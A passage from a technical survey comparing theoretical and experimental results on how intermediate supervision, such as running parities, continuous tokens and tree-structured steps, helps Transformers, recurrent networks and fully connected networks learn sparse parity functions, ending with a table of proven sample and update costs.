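Much of the tree is already built into the architecture, so training only has to find which values to multiply. Fixed gates assign each layer to its level of the tree, a mask prevents each product from using values from its own level or higher, and the sequence includes $k - 1$ blank positions for the hidden products.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, use running parities and remove them one by one, starting with the first. Once the model can compute the parity of the first three hidden bits directly, its answer for four bits is wrong exactly when the fourth bit is 1, so the single bit added at each stage is easy to detect. The proof is for linear attention with a fixed zigzag function that turns the count of ones into a parity, and it uses about $T^3$ examples per stage, up to logarithmic factors.

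Models that answer directly may be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In related experiments on counting modulo a number, Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as they removed more intermediate steps. The theorem, by contrast, guarantees correct answers on every input, and they attribute this difference mainly to the theorem's model having the parity function built in.

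*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from the start on final answers alone, without written steps. The model stores intermediate results as vectors, called continuous tokens. The inputs become harder in stages. In stage $i$, the first $i$ bits vary and the rest equal $+1$. The model gets more continuous tokens as the stages advance.

A one-layer, one-head Transformer trained on 20-bit inputs with 10 hidden bits kept nearly perfect accuracy through all 20 stages. A model with the same staged inputs but no continuous tokens got steadily worse, and one with neither stayed at 50 percent. For the parity of all the bits, the paper proves that one large gradient step can move 99 percent of the attention to the latest continuous token. The proof guarantees this with a probability of only one quarter, and it assumes that the token already encodes the previous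 parity perfectly and that only the attention keys are trained.

The staged inputs supply partial results in another form. When all bits after the fifth equal $+1$, the final label is the parity of the hidden bits among the first five. Someone who can choose inputs this freely could also find the subset directly by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the label changes. But the model without continuous tokens had the same labels and still performed worse, so having a place to store intermediate results also helped.

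### How much of the gain comes from attention

Finding the hidden subset from running parities requires no neural network. Comparing two consecutive running parities reveals the value of the hidden bit added between them, and a wrong position matches this value in only half of the examples. With $T = 64$ and $k = 32$, the expected number of wrong positions that match in all of 20 examples is 0.002, summed over all the steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves that a number of examples proportional to $\log T$ is enough to recover the whole subset if every chain adds the bits in the same order.

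Labels for the intermediate steps also help when the model answers without writing those steps out. In experiments from *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small Transformers answering this way solved parity in 15 of 18 runs when training included running targets. When the final answer was the only target, they reached 66 percent accuracy at length 8 and 50 percent on longer inputs. Replacing the steps with filler tokens made no difference.

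Recurrent networks benefit from the same labels. Wies and colleagues proved that a plain recurrent network, which has no attention, can learn the tree with a polynomial number of examples and updates. Their proof uses teacher forcing, then bounds the errors that arise when the network relies on its own output. The final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so if each of 31 steps fails once in a thousand cases, the final error rate is at most 3.1 percent.

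Even a linear model with separate weights for every position can learn parity when given suitable intermediate steps. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that about $\log T$ intermediate tokens are enough. One way to choose them is to write the number of ones in binary. For seven hidden bits, the first token is 1 if at least four of the bits are ones. The second is 1 if the count is still at least two after subtracting four when the first token is 1. The third is 1 if the count is still at least one after also subtracting two when the second token is 1, so it equals the parity. Each token is a threshold on a weighted sum of earlier values. The tree of two-bit products would not work here because a linear model cannot compute the XOR of two bits in one step.

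Malach also proved that shorter chains can require more search. Steps that each compute a parity of up to $q$ bits shorten the chain by a factor of about $q$, but the computation needed to learn a step grows exponentially with $q$. For 64 hidden bits among 1,000, a chain of two-bit steps has 63 products, and there are about 500,000 possible pairs of input bits. Eight-bit steps shorten the chain to nine steps, but there are $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose eight input bits.

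Tsilivis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that intermediate steps help fully connected networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on parities of 12 hidden bits among 25, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. During training, the input also contained 11 running parities as hints, which they gradually replaced with zeros. The network learned to predict the parity from the original 25 bits alone, while training without hints failed. Mixing examples with different numbers of hints worked as well as removing the hints in stages. The setup differs from the Transformer experiments because the hints were inputs rather than additional targets.

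Fully connected networks should also be able to learn the tree itself. Glasgow proved that an ordinary ReLU network can learn the XOR of two hidden bits from about $T$ examples. If each product depends only on the level below it, its possible inputs are again independent random bits, so a separate small network could learn each product. This would take fewer examples than the $T^2$ in Kim and Suzuki's proof, although both are upper bounds.

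The proven costs for learners with intermediate steps are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors in the number of examples:

| Result | Learner | Steps in training | Examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Suzuki | One-layer Transformer, teacher forcing | Tree | Just over $T^2$ | 1 |
| Wen and colleagues | One-layer Transformer | Running parities | $T$ | Constant |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers | Tree, removed by level | Just over $T^2$ per stage | $\log_2 k$ |
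| Tsilivis and colleagues | One-layer linear attention | Running parities, removed singly | $T^3$ per stage | About $kT$ |
| Wies and colleagues | Recurrent network | Tree | Polynomial in $T$ | Polynomial in $T$ |

The exponential speedup therefore comes from the intermediate supervision. Attention selects the values for each step, but in several of these proofs it is close to a fully connected layer. In Kim and Suzuki's model, every product has its own score for each earlier position, and these scores do not depend on the bits. In the model of Tsilivis and colleagues, each output is the zigzag function applied to a weighted sum of the earlier values, with a separate weight for each. Softmax does make it possible to learn a product in one very large gradient step, as it did for XOR.

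Attention may still reduce the number of examples or parameters needed when both architectures have the same labels, but none of these parity experiments compares them with equal resources. Malach roughly compared them on another task, multiplying two four-digit numbers with written steps. An MLP with 775 million parameters got 99.5 percent of the digits right, while a Transformer with 70 million got 72 percent. Malach notes that a bigger Transformer might do better.
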